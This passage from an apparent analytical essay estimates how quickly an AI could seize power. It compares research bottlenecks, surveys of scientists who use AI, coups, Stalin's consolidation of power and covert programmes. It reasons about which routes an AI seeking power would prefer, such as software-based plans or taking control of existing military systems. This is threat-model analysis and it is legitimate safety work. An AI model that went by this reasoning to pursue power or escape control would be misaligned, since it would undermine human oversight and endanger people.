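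*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) uses a less restrictive model with several stages. It divides research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing, and multiplies the productivities of these four stages together. Poor testing lowers the result, but a tenfold improvement in any one stage still raises it tenfold. In Jones and Tonetti's model, that could happen only if the improved stage accounted for nearly all the cost.

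Weak-links models may also overstate how much slow tasks would delay a takeover, because a takeover would need far fewer tasks than an economy, which has to provide everything people buy, from haircuts to medical care. But the argument that overall progress depends on the average doesn't apply to a single plan, which has to wait for its slowest necessary step. If an AI had several possible routes to power, the date of a takeover would depend on the slowest step of the fastest route, as it did for the Manhattan Project's two routes to a bomb.

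### Evidence from scientists who use AI

Scientists are already finding that faster thinking can move a delay elsewhere. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about a quarter had a smaller one.

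This fits Amdahl's formula, but AI could still be speeding up science even as the list of untested ideas grows. If researchers can pick the best ten ideas out of a hundred instead of testing the only ten they have, they may need fewer experiments to find something that works. The survey also measures scientists' opinions rather than how long their work took. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may have been overrepresented.

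Checking AI's work also takes time. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking the output, according to one of the study's lead authors. An AI could check a mathematical proof quickly, but Hall points out that testing a predicted protein function requires making the protein in a laboratory and trying it in a living system.

The potential gain seems to vary greatly between fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled scenarios, not forecasts, of how much AI could increase scientific output. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI and rise by up to 15 or 16 times if AI automated every non-physical stage. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according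 to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

An AI seeking power would therefore have a reason to prefer plans that depend on software over plans that need new biology or machines. If its plan needed no new technology, the evidence about research would hardly apply.

### Coups and covert programmes

A coup may be a better comparison than a construction project for an AI that tries to take over existing institutions, because coup plotters use soldiers, weapons and government offices that are already there. Lists of coups generally give the date of each attempt and whether it succeeded, but they don't usually say when the plotting began, so they can't be used to calculate the share of time spent on planning.

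Portugal's 1974 coup has a fairly clear starting point. Discontented army officers first met in secret on 9 September 1973 and overthrew the government on 25 April 1974, 228 days later. The coup itself took about a day. If all the time before that day counts as planning, the planning share is more than 99% and the speed-up ceiling is more than 200-fold.

That figure is as misleading as the one for Ukraine's airfield strike. The officers first met to complain about promotions, and they needed time to recruit colleagues and agree on what they wanted. Even a perfect plan on the first day would not have given them enough supporters to carry it out.

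People can also gain power slowly from a position they already hold. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922 and took until about 1929 to defeat his main rivals. He spent those years promoting loyal officials and switching allies, and had to wait for others to make decisions or mistakes he could exploit. A faster thinker might have spotted these opportunities sooner but could not have created all of them.

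Covert programmes are a better comparison if the AI has to build something in secret. Ukraine's airfield strike was one, but there is no public breakdown of its 557 days. The Manhattan Project was also secret, although it had a government's money and protection. Good timing data are scarce because people who run secret programmes hide when they started, and the best-hidden programmes may never become known.

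The right comparison depends on the AI's starting position. An AI that already controlled many of an army's weapons and communications would be like a coup plotter who needed to recruit few soldiers, so it might need very little physical or institutional time. But coups normally take over one country, and an AI might have to take over several at once before other countries could respond. An AI that had to build its own robots and data centres would be closer to the Manhattan Project without the government's help.
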